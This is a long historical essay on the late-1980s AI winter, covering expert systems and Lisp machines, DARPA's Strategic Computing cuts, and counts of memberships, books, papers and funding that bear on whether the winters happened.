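The industry that had grown out of symbolic AI began to fail in 1986 and 1987, while neural networks were coming back. It sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Lighthill had complained that people had to supply the knowledge in AI programs separately for each subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had developed the DENDRAL program that Lighthill praised, turned this requirement into a business. He claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

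### Rules and an inference engine

An expert system has two parts. The rule base holds a specialist's knowledge as "if … then" statements, and the inference engine is a general program that works out which rules apply. The engine contains no knowledge of the subject, so a company can sell it separately as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own rules.

An invented example with three rules for checking a computer order shows how the parts work together:

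1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If there are more circuit boards than slots, add a cabinet.
3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive, and other boards already fill every slot. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller has no free slot, so rule 2 adds a cabinet, and rule 3 adds the cabinet's power supply. No more rules apply, so the engine stops. It can explain its result by listing the rules it used in order. The people who wrote such rules called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed specialists, ran test cases and traced each mistake back to the rule that had caused it.

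XCON, the most famous expert system, turned customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VAX computers into complete manufacturing plans. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, which is less than $7 million a year.

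### Computers built for Lisp

Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, stores everything as lists. Each link in a list holds two memory addresses. On the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used, both addresses had to fit into 36 bits, so each had 18. A program could therefore reach only 2¹⁸ (262,144) memory locations, which was too few for a large expert system.

In the 1970s researchers at MIT built a computer that had room for larger programs and used instructions designed for Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the example of a short program that took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the MIT machine. Each machine also served one person at a time, so programmers no longer had to share a processor. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., came out of the MIT laboratory to sell Lisp machines, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the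 market.

### Japan's plan and the replies to it

In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason, hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures. Accounts usually put its budget at about $850 million. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems.

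Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which had about £350 million, and Europe with a joint programme called ESPRIT. In the United States, companies formed a research consortium. Its most ambitious project was Cyc, an attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of facts would take 2,000 years of human work.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort with an application for each service: robotic vehicles for the Army, battle management software for the Navy and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force. DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid, with chips and parallel computers at the bottom, AI software in the middle and these applications at the top. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic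 Computing*, point out a basic flaw. Work on every level began at the same time, so the application builders had to use existing technology while they waited for the inventions meant to make their work possible.

### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the main American AI conference, held in Austin, Texas, included a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". The panelists were the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, Ronald Ohlander of DARPA, Roger Schank of Yale, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott, the designer of XCON. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, shows that Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the session, gave the panel's warning. Later accounts disagree about who gave it, and some credit Minsky, but the transcript mentions him only because Waldrop had been at a seminar with him that week.

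Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case five years ahead. Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation project would get nowhere, and Japan's government would abandon computing. Every startup would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger would lose interest. A backlash would then cut off money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". He did not think even a milder version was very likely.

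Schank, on the panel, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", though a popular retelling says the panel described pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders. He worried that large companies were setting up AI groups with barely trained staff, and that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI, and thought they would become better informed. Ohlander expected a shakeout among the companies but steady government funding. Asked whether DARPA might drop its new speech research as it had in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil".

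One exchange suggested that the industry had few proven successes. An audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several, but he did not know how regularly companies used them or how much money they saved.

### Workstations overtake Lisp machines

Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, ran into trouble first. In *Re: Symbolics stock*, Horton (1988) reprinted an IEEE news report that the company had lost money for six quarters in a row, which puts the first loss in the second half of 1986. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue by fiscal year:

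| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45 percent in two years, while revenue from services, including training and consulting, doubled. Existing customers apparently kept using their machines, but fewer people bought new ones.

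Price was the main reason. In 1988 the main Symbolics series of Lisp machines cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun Microsystems sold a general-purpose workstation, starting at $14,000, that ran Lisp well enough for development. The best Lisp machines were still faster, but even their makers were driving prices down. Texas Instruments put a Lisp processor into an Apple Macintosh and sold the result for $15,000 to $25,000. It was about two and a half times as fast as the company's $40,000 Lisp machine of 1984, so speed per dollar had at least quadrupled in four years.

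Software companies then made it easier for customers to leave Lisp machines. Tech Monitor reported that firms such as Carnegie Group were rewriting their tools in C, which ran on ordinary computers, just as Symbolics was laying off 160 people, 17 percent of its staff. Symbolics later cut about a tenth of its remaining 730 employees, Tech Monitor also reported. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* names the company as the probable customer whose failure added to Texas Instruments' losses that year.

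Symbolics also made mistakes. Its main series came out about a year late and the next one about two years late. Its chairman and president fought over strategy until the board forced both out in early 1988. The company filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

Graylin and colleagues also link the fall in sales to the end of funding for the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, because many of its contractors had bought Symbolics machines. It is plausible that Symbolics depended on these contractors, but the programme's funding did not end when sales fell. Roland and Shiman report that the missile defence office gave DARPA's computing programme $15.2 million in 1987 and increased its contribution each year until 1992. Much of this money went to parallel computers, so Symbolics may have suffered from a change in what the office bought.

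### The cost of keeping rules up to date

Customers also had a maintenance problem, which cheap workstations did not solve. In the three-rule example, suppose the manufacturer introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still adds a separate controller, which fills one slot too many, so rule 2 adds an unnecessary cabinet and rule 3 an unnecessary power supply. Someone has to notice the mistake, correct rule 1 and check whether any other rule relied on the old version. A system with 480 rules has 114,960 pairs of rules that might affect each other, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

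By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), the total would be $5.9 million a year. That would be well worth spending if the systems saved $40 million a year, but it would use up nearly all the savings if the $40 million was spread over six years. Few other companies could afford such a team, especially because a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh observes that companies that had bought expert systems to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain them. Thomas Martin, who directed the AI programme at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, said in the article Horton reprinted that the industry had "vastly underrated" the training required.

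Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, another ambitious research idea that startups with university connections brought to market at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, probably in part because the same database software can store any company's records, while an expert system needs a new set of rules for every task.

### DARPA changes course

In the summer of 1987, the Army's autonomous vehicle crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, driving around gullies and bushes. In a road test that November, it averaged 14 kilometres per hour, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic trash cans.

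The day after that test, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". He thought the engineers at Martin Marietta, the contractor, spent much of their time looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA ended development and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers, but few used it. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

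Budget cuts had already weakened Strategic Computing. In December 1985 the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Between January and July 1986, DARPA's computing offices lost 31 percent of their budget for the year. The programme for parallel computers lost more than a third of its money, but Strategic Computing's AI programme lost about 8 percent.

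The larger blow to AI came from Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He thought the agency was too small to force progress and should ride technical trends as a surfer rides waves. He considered parallel computing such a wave, but not AI. He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked computing power and fundamental ideas, and he compared the current effort to rowing to the moon. At Carnegie Mellon, after a briefing on three years of progress in speech, navigation and language, he told the researchers that he "didn't see any new ideas".

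Schwartz cut spending on AI and robotics by about a third in two years, although Strategic Computing as a whole received its largest budget, $132 million, in 1988. He raised funding for speech recognition and Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, but cut expert systems, which he considered the clearest case of the flawed approach. Yet an expert system that DARPA had built for the Navy already took 90 minutes to do planning work that took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991, but high-performance computing had replaced machine intelligence as the main goal.

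### The scenario and the outcome

| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | The vehicle met its 1987 targets, but DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The programme continued with a different emphasis. |
| The Fifth Generation project fails and Japan leaves computing at once | The project missed its main goals but ran until 1992. Japan's government did not give up on computing. |
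| Every startup fails | Both Lisp machine startups went bankrupt, Symbolics only in the 1990s. Some software companies survived by changing their products. |
| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments was still launching Lisp products in 1988, despite losses, and left the field later. |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get, but DARPA continued to fund AI. |
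| Researchers rename their projects | Many did. |

The decline broadly followed McDermott's scenario but was slower and less complete than Haigh suggests when he writes that the disaster took place "just as described". The Fifth Generation project outlasted McDermott's deadline by three years, so its end cannot have started the American collapse.

### Broken promises, budget cuts or cheap hardware?

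Falling hardware prices explain the decline of the Lisp machine makers better than the usual account of this winter, which is that AI researchers promised too much. Symbolics began losing money more than a year before DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle, and customers who switched to Sun workstations could still write Lisp programs. Symbolics would probably have lost most of its market even if every expert system had worked.

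The leading expert system software companies also lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. The cost of staffing and maintaining expert systems explains their losses better than falling hardware prices, which should have helped them find customers. In a sense the companies broke a promise, because they had offered a replacement for scarce and expensive experts. But XCON did its job well and was still too much trouble for most companies to copy.

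Overall budget cuts are the weakest explanation for the collapse. They seriously damaged Strategic Computing in 1986, but AI suffered most after the programme's total budget had recovered, when Schwartz chose to cut AI funding because he doubted the ideas behind the research. Roland and Shiman attribute the cuts to Congress and DARPA's own leaders, not to angry company presidents, so Schank seems to have been right that companies would be disappointed but wrong about how this would affect researchers.

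Promises did help make the collapse so large. Feigenbaum's forecasts and the fear of Japan had brought in customers and public money much faster than the technology justified. Graylin and colleagues note that Symbolics' early growth was so fast that it hid the company's weaknesses.

### AI under other names

The renaming of AI work had begun before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his four-person group was trying to drop the term "AI" and already preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems". He called this "expectation management". According to Haigh's later article in Communications of the ACM, companies in the 1990s sold the basic technique of expert systems, automating a process with coded rules, as "business logic". Rules also became central to network security. Much work on neural networks and statistical methods continued under the name "machine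 learning", though not always to avoid the term "AI".

Universities changed more slowly. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became scarcer, which reduced opportunities for doctoral students and young researchers. Attendance at AI conferences also fell sharply. The slump may have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

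The loss of confidence in rules encouraged work on other methods, especially those based on probability. Some expert systems had attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions but calculated it from arbitrary rules. Judea Pearl of the University of California developed Bayesian networks, which connect possible causes to observations and update every probability as new evidence arrives.

For example, suppose a computer screen is dark if it is broken or if the power is out, and each has a 10 percent chance, independently of the other. The chance of a dark screen is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. When a user finds the screen dark, the probability that it is broken rises from 10 percent to 10/19, or about 53 percent. If the user then learns that the power is out, the probability drops back to 10 percent, because the power cut explains the dark screen. A simple rule such as "if the screen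 is dark, it is probably broken" cannot make this correction unless someone writes an exception for power cuts.

Pearl published his main book on the method in 1988, just as the expert systems market was failing. Statistical work on speech had started even earlier, at IBM in the 1970s, though IBM did not call the project AI. Fred Jelinek's group there used a large collection of text, rather than handwritten grammar rules, to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, and the program chose the most probable words for the sounds it received. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. As computers became cheaper, this stopped being an obstacle, and by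 about 1992 statistical methods were replacing handwritten rules throughout language processing.

Rodney Brooks of MIT rejected a different part of the symbolic approach. Shakey had built a model of its surroundings, planned within the model and only then moved. Brooks pointed out that insects move fluidly with tiny brains, and he argued that robots should also act by responding directly to the world. He became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. By the early 2000s, people were using millions of robot vacuum cleaners from iRobot, a company he had founded with his students.

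## What do counts of people, papers and mentions show?

Most of the evidence for the two winters comes from budgets, contracts and the memories of people who won or lost them. Counts of AI's members, conference visitors and papers should also have fallen if the whole field shrank in the 1970s and again after 1987, but the counts that exist for the 1970s rose. After 1986, conference attendance and mentions of AI in books fell sharply, but researchers kept publishing papers and the number working on neural networks multiplied.

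### The membership of SIGART

Haigh's main evidence against a first AI winter is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing. AI enthusiasts founded the group in 1966, and in the 1970s its bulletin was the main place to share news and research abstracts. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

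Yearly growth rates make these periods comparable. SIGART's membership grew by a factor of 2.82 from 1973 to 1978, or about 23 percent a year. The table also includes American bachelor's degrees in computer science, which Haigh gives in a later article in Communications of the ACM.

| Count | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members, 1969–1973 | About 620 | 1,241 | 19% |
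| SIGART members, 1973–1978 | 1,241 | 3,500 | 23% |
| ACM members, 1969–1978 | More than 25,700 | About 38,500 | Under 5% |
| Computer science degrees, 1970–71 to 1980–81 | 2,388 | 15,121 | 20% |

The ACM totals follow from Haigh's remark that one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART in 1978. In 1969 the share had been no more than about one in 41. So AI was gaining ground inside the ACM during the years usually called a winter, and faster than before.

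The membership figures show no decline, but the comparison with the ACM may be too weak to show that a growing share of computer scientists were interested in AI. Computer science degrees grew almost as fast as SIGART, so much of the group's growth could reflect a rise in the number of computer scientists, a steady fraction of whom liked AI. A comparison with other special interest groups, such as those for databases or graphics, would test this better, but Haigh does not make one.

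The two membership figures are also five years apart, so they cannot rule out a dip in, say, 1975 that the group had made up by 1978. Members did not have to do any AI research, either. A few years later the *SIGART Bulletin* described American AI research as having three parts: "a few highly visible sites with major efforts", many sites with fewer workers, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. People from all three could join, and the figures count every member equally, whether a curious programmer or the head of a laboratory.

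### Books up to 1980

Haigh's second source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of scanned books, as a share of all phrases of the same length. In English books, use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. "Cybernetics" and "automata" became much rarer over the 1970s, so the rise of "artificial intelligence" was not just part of a growing interest in all thinking machines.

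This supports Haigh on interest, but the stall in the 1960s casts doubt on using mentions of the phrase to measure the health of the field. Money was plentiful then. ARPA was building up the laboratories at MIT and Stanford, and most histories treat the period as a golden age. Since mentions didn't track funding in those years, they could also have risen when money was short.

Counts of mentions also include hostile ones. Several books of the period attacked AI researchers' promises, and each added to the count just as a textbook did. Books also take years to write, so a rise in mentions in 1977 may reflect what interested authors in 1974.

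### Why a growing field can still lose money

Haigh argues that people came to treat the bad years of a few laboratories as bad years for the whole field, while AI was spreading to many more universities in many countries. He suspects that counts of students, researchers, conference attendees and papers in the 1970s and 1980s would show "a march toward disciplinary professionalization" more than booms and busts. He calls his two sources a first step, which is fair because neither directly counts researchers or papers.

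Neither source measures money. If ARPA supplied 75 percent of American AI funding, the estimate Olazaran cites, and cut its funding by a third while every other funder increased theirs by half, total funding would fall by 12.5 percent. If the number of researchers also doubled, funding per researcher would fall by 56 percent. These changes are hypothetical, but they show that membership could rise sharply during a serious shortage of money.

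Haigh allows that people at the "highly visible sites" were perhaps suffering while general interest in AI kept growing. Those sites still led the research. Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which had nearly 1,000 registrants, came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and people whom Simon or his student Feigenbaum had taught. McCorduck, whom Haigh quotes, noticed that laboratories other than MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon had less of a presence than she expected in a field of that size. Cuts at those four laboratories could therefore slow the best-known research even as people continued to join SIGART.

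Haigh has good evidence against a general loss of interest in the 1970s. This refutes accounts in which the whole field stalled, but it doesn't show how much the leading laboratories lost.

### Conference attendance after 1986

The second winter looks different. In a third article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. He gives no head counts, so it is unclear how far attendance fell.

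Some of the people who stopped attending the main American AI conference had probably never been researchers. By 1984 it felt like a trade show, with startups selling expert systems and large companies hiring almost anyone with a few months of AI experience. When the startups failed and the companies closed their AI groups, those visitors had no reason to return. The first years of falling attendance therefore reflect the end of an industry as well as any change in the science.

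Attendance was still falling in the late 1990s, perhaps because researchers had moved to other meetings. The collapse of the industry cannot easily explain the decline in those years. In the 1980s two general conferences dominated, IJCAI and the meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. By the early 2010s AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. The neural network conference that began in Denver in 1987 eventually grew much larger than the American association's meeting. In 2011 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested.

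The answer therefore depends on which meetings one counts. Counting only the two general conferences would exaggerate the decline, because it would miss everyone who had left for a specialised meeting. The recovery would look too large if one counted all dozen, because a researcher who went to one conference in 1986 and three in 2012 would be counted once in 1986 and three times in 2012.

AI teaching did not decline when attendance did. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 included one AI course among 22, for master's students and undergraduates specialising in theory. The committee described the course as "essentially descriptive", which suggests that it did not think AI had much settled theory to teach. According to Haigh's second article in Communications of the ACM, a task force in 1988 made AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science. The 1991 curriculum, published in the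 middle of the second winter, made it one of ten subjects that every student should cover, though for only nine lecture hours. Curricula change slowly, so the committees may have been responding to the boom. But their recommendations meant that more students would study AI in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

### Words in books and abstracts after 1980

In Google Books, use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" spiked in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade "expert systems" was just as common. Both phrases then declined steeply, with "expert systems" falling faster. By 2010, writers were using "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining.

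The Ngram curve shows the second winter more clearly than any other count, but it probably also exaggerates it most, because it tracks the reputation of a label that many researchers had good reason to avoid after 1987. By the end of the 1990s, anyone could buy Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer. It descended from IBM's statistical work on speech, which the company had never called AI, so a book about the program could easily leave out the phrase "artificial intelligence". So could a book about the neural networks that banks were using to read cheques.

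*A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) traces which AI keywords occur together in the abstracts of scientific papers. General AI terms, along with "logic programming" and "Turing machine", had spread widely in the early days but disappeared around 1995. In the books, the fall had begun by the start of that decade, which suggests that researchers kept the old vocabulary for some years after publishers and the public had lost interest.

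The two sources disagree about expert systems. Expert systems were vanishing from books in the 1990s, but *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* describes them as starting to emerge as a research speciality at about that time. It groups expert systems with agent-based systems, which may explain the difference. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, became fashionable as the World Wide Web spread after 1994, so they could have made the whole group grow. Academics may also have kept studying expert systems after the market for them had disappeared.

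### The gap in Turing Awards

Prizes are another measure of standing. AI researchers won the Turing Award three times in its first ten years, the last time in 1975, when Newell and Simon shared it. The next award for AI came 19 years later, in 1994, when Feigenbaum shared it with Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, who had built speech recognition systems. In between, nine people won it for theoretical computer science, mainly the mathematical analysis of algorithms. After 1994, the next 16 awards went to work outside AI, until Judea Pearl won in 2011 for his work on reasoning with probabilities.

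The first gap covers the whole expert systems boom, when AI had more money than ever before, so it does not match any winter. This is because awards usually come many years after the research. The award to Feigenbaum and Reddy, for example, came deep in the second winter for work done before it.

Gaps of this length are not very surprising. The 1991 curriculum divided computer science into ten subjects. If each had an equal chance of the award every year, any one of them would go sixteen years without winning about 19 percent of the time. It would win no more than once in 35 years, as AI did between 1976 and 2010, about 12 percent of the time. The gap does show that AI lost the privileged place it had held before 1975, when the early committees chose it far more often than one year in ten, but this does not by itself mean that the field declined.

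### Scientific papers

Counts of papers measure research more directly than counts of memberships or mentions. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) used 60 years of abstracts from Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, to count papers on AI topics by institutions in the two countries. It found that the total volume in each grew with "a remarkable regularity" over decades. China's output grew faster at first, and its growth slowed when it caught up with America's.

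A long slump in either period would not fit that description, so neither winter seems to have interrupted the growth of the American literature for long. This is the best evidence that research continued when the money and the publicity went away. A curve that looks regular over decades could still hide a slow year or two. Doctoral students and researchers on multi-year grants also keep publishing for some time after a funder stops signing new contracts.

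Steady growth is weak evidence against a winter, because nearly every science published more each year. If all of science grew by 5 percent a year and AI by 3 percent, after ten years AI would be publishing 34 percent more papers, but its share of the total would have dropped by about 17 percent. Researchers in the field might well call that a bad decade. Whether a winter is visible can therefore depend on whether one counts AI papers or measures their share of all papers. Ish and his colleagues describe total volumes, which cannot reveal a falling share.

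Counts can also fall for trivial reasons. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks papers, citations and authors in five areas of AI. It attributes a drop in the number of papers in one area in 2012 to the fact that some of the relevant conferences did not take place that year. That same year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the image recognition contest with a neural network. A historian who had only this series of paper counts might date a small winter to the moment when deep learning broke through. The number of authors does not rise until 2015 and peaks in 2023, which would make the recovery look even later.

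This problem is worse for the 1970s, when the field had far fewer regular meetings. IJCAI was then held every second year, so it added a large batch of papers in one year and none in the next.

### How many people worked on neural networks?

Counts of AI largely missed the people working on neural networks. Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, who studied new technologies at MIT's business school, counted them separately in *The emergence of a new technology* (1989), using a database of 2,740 abstracts of neural network papers from 1969 to 1988. According to Olazaran, they found that the research community grew fastest from 1986 to 1988, at a rate of 60 percent, and that it expanded from 200 members to 1,200.

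Those numbers cannot all apply to the same two years. At 60 percent growth a year, a group of 200 people would reach 512 in two years and 1,200 in almost four. Growing from 200 to 1,200 in two years would require 145 percent growth a year.

Rappa and Debackere's 1990 survey helps to show which figure is more plausible. Of the roughly 700 neural network researchers who replied, a quarter had entered the field before 1984, 150 in 1986 and 160 in 1987. That leaves about 215 who entered in the other years from 1984 on. If all of them came in 1984 and 1985, the group grew from 390 to 700 people during 1986 and 1987, or 34 percent a year. If none of them did, it grew from 175 to 485, or 66 percent a year. The true rate for these respondents lies between the two, so 60 percent a year is believable but 145 percent is not. The sixfold increase probably took closer to four years.

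Even this range may be too high. For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) found people to survey through publications from 1988 and 1989. This left out anyone who had worked on neural networks in the 1970s and given up, which makes the early community look smaller and its later growth faster. The survey was otherwise careful. They identified more than 3,000 researchers, found addresses for 2,037 of them in 35 countries and received 720 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 38 percent. Respondents did not differ significantly from the rest in country, discipline or type of institution.

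The size of the field is less certain than its growth. Counting people in the abstracts gave 1,200 for 1988, while the search for survey addresses, which covered two years and included books, found more than 3,000. The International Neural Network Society's membership, as reported by Olazaran, is closer to the higher figure. It grew from 1,200 at the end of 1987, the year the society was announced, to 3,500 by 1989, a number SIGART had taken twelve years to reach.

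Rappa and Debackere estimate that perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. If the figure of 200 in the abstracts refers to the mid-1980s, the field had hardly grown in more than ten years, and may have shrunk, while SIGART's membership was rising fast. That fits the word "winter" much better than anything in the counts for AI as a whole. But the database begins in 1969, the year *Perceptrons* came out, so without earlier years for comparison it cannot show whether numbers fell after the book appeared.

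The survey also shows why counts of people in AI would have missed the revival. Only 18 percent of the respondents came from computer science, while 34 percent were electrical engineers and 19 percent were physical scientists. Many of these engineers and scientists would have had little reason to join SIGART or attend an AI conference. While attendance at AI conferences was falling after 1986, people from other disciplines were quickly joining neural network research.

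Rappa and Debackere called the quarter who had entered earliest "pioneers". Among those working at universities, nearly 70 percent of the pioneers had started as students, compared with 54 percent of the later arrivals. Pioneers also said they had been influenced less by the availability of funding and more by the subject's intellectual appeal. This fits the idea that a few committed people kept the subject going through the lean years. However, students driven out by a lack of money were no longer publishing in 1988 and never received a questionnaire, so the survey does not show that funding was unimportant.

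### South Korea

Conference attendance, English books and Turing Awards mostly reflect the United States and Britain. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that South Korean AI grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, citing a 2018 article by Y. Shin about the "spring" of Korean AI research. Haigh gives no figures, and South Korea started from a small base, so its growth could not have made up for the American losses. But it shows that the second winter was not worldwide. Haigh thinks historians writing in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project and will have to revise the story as they look elsewhere.

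Continental Europe is another candidate. The West German government started a neural network programme in 1988, and the European Community started several between 1988 and 1990, while Schwartz was cutting AI funding at DARPA. These programmes funded neural networks but not expert systems, so a German researcher's experience of those years would have depended on the method they used as well as their country.

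### Sixteen drawings of the same history

Popular histories often illustrate the winters with a wavy line that rises for each summer and sinks for each winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, collected sixteen such drawings from papers, blogs and presentations. They put each drawing on a "temperature" scale from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest, and combined the results. The drawings generally show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

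Pitkäranta and Hyvönen object that this period had a boom of its own. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his colleagues proposed a "Semantic Web", in which pages would carry data that programs could interpret, so that software agents could search, reason and make arrangements for their users. The idea drew directly on symbolic AI's use of logic and explicit knowledge, and it set off a surge of research between 2000 and 2010. It appears in none of the sixteen drawings. One reason may be that the ACM's classification of computer science puts the Semantic Web under information systems instead of AI.

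Their complaint is reasonable, although they have an interest in the matter, since Hyvönen works on the Semantic Web. Agents also went through a cycle of hype. In a 1996 survey, the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, Nwana and a colleague admitted that expectations had been too high.

The combined curve records a popular memory of AI's history and is not evidence about the field itself. Rescaling forces every drawing to reach −10 somewhere, so the curve would show a deep winter even if all sixteen artists had thought that AI only slowed for a while. The drawings are also not independent observations, since anyone sketching the history of AI has probably seen earlier sketches. The popular memory does not match the usual dates either. The online summary Haigh quotes ends the second winter in 1993,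 two years before the long cold spell in the drawings begins.

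## How far did funding fall, and can a winter be dated?

The best yearly series of AI funding comes from the National Research Council and covers American federal spending from 1984 to 1988, using figures that Goldstein published in 1992. It begins four years after the first winter is usually said to have ended and stops a year after the second began. For the 1970s, the histories mostly give single figures and the budgets of larger programmes that included AI.

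### What the records cover

ARPA's spending matters most because the agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, as Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM. But for most of that decade ARPA had no separate budget for AI. According to the National Research Council, which draws on Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of ARPA's computing office, the office set up a formal AI programme only after Larry Roberts became its director in 1969. Until then, ARPA funded AI through larger packages such as Project MAC. Newell recalled that his group at Carnegie Mellon told ARPA its plans "in sort of general terms" and then did what it thought right. There can therefore be no official series of AI spending for the 1960s, the baseline from which funding supposedly fell.

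Roland and Shiman give two broader measures for the 1970s. Robert Fossum, then DARPA's director, told Congress in 1981 that the agency's total inflation-adjusted funding had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. It had not recovered by 1979. Inflation-adjusted federal funding for all research in mathematics and computer science did not regain its 1967 level until 1982 or 1983.

Neither measure isolates AI. The National Research Council does discuss AI specifically, and writes that ARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" under Roberts, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the early 1970s. But the Council gives no yearly amounts, and Roberts left before Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975 and put more pressure on AI researchers.

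The National Research Council combines the National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI grants with those of NASA, the National Institutes of Health and other civilian agencies. The combined total rose from $17 million in 1984 to $45 million in 1988. This total sets an upper limit on NSF's AI spending but does not show whether NSF's own grants rose or fell.

The British accounts of the cuts after Lighthill's survey give no yearly totals, though the Science Research Council's annual reports may contain them. Without those totals, the best clue to the depth of the cuts is that Edinburgh's AI department nearly quadrupled its academic staff once government money returned in 1983.

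### How inflation shrinks a flat budget

Prices rose so fast in the 1970s that a laboratory could lose much of its funding without anyone cutting its grant. To compare amounts from different years, economists convert them to constant dollars:

value in base-year dollars = amount × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in the year of payment)

ARPA's speech programme, for example, cost about $3 million a year from 1971. The table is based on exactly $3 million every year, adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index.

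| Year | Price index (1982–84 = 100) | Value of $3 million in 1971 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 40.5 | $3.00 million |
| 1972 | 41.8 | $2.91 million |
| 1973 | 44.4 | $2.74 million |
| 1974 | 49.3 | $2.46 million |
| 1975 | 53.8 | $2.26 million |
| 1976 | 56.9 | $2.14 million |

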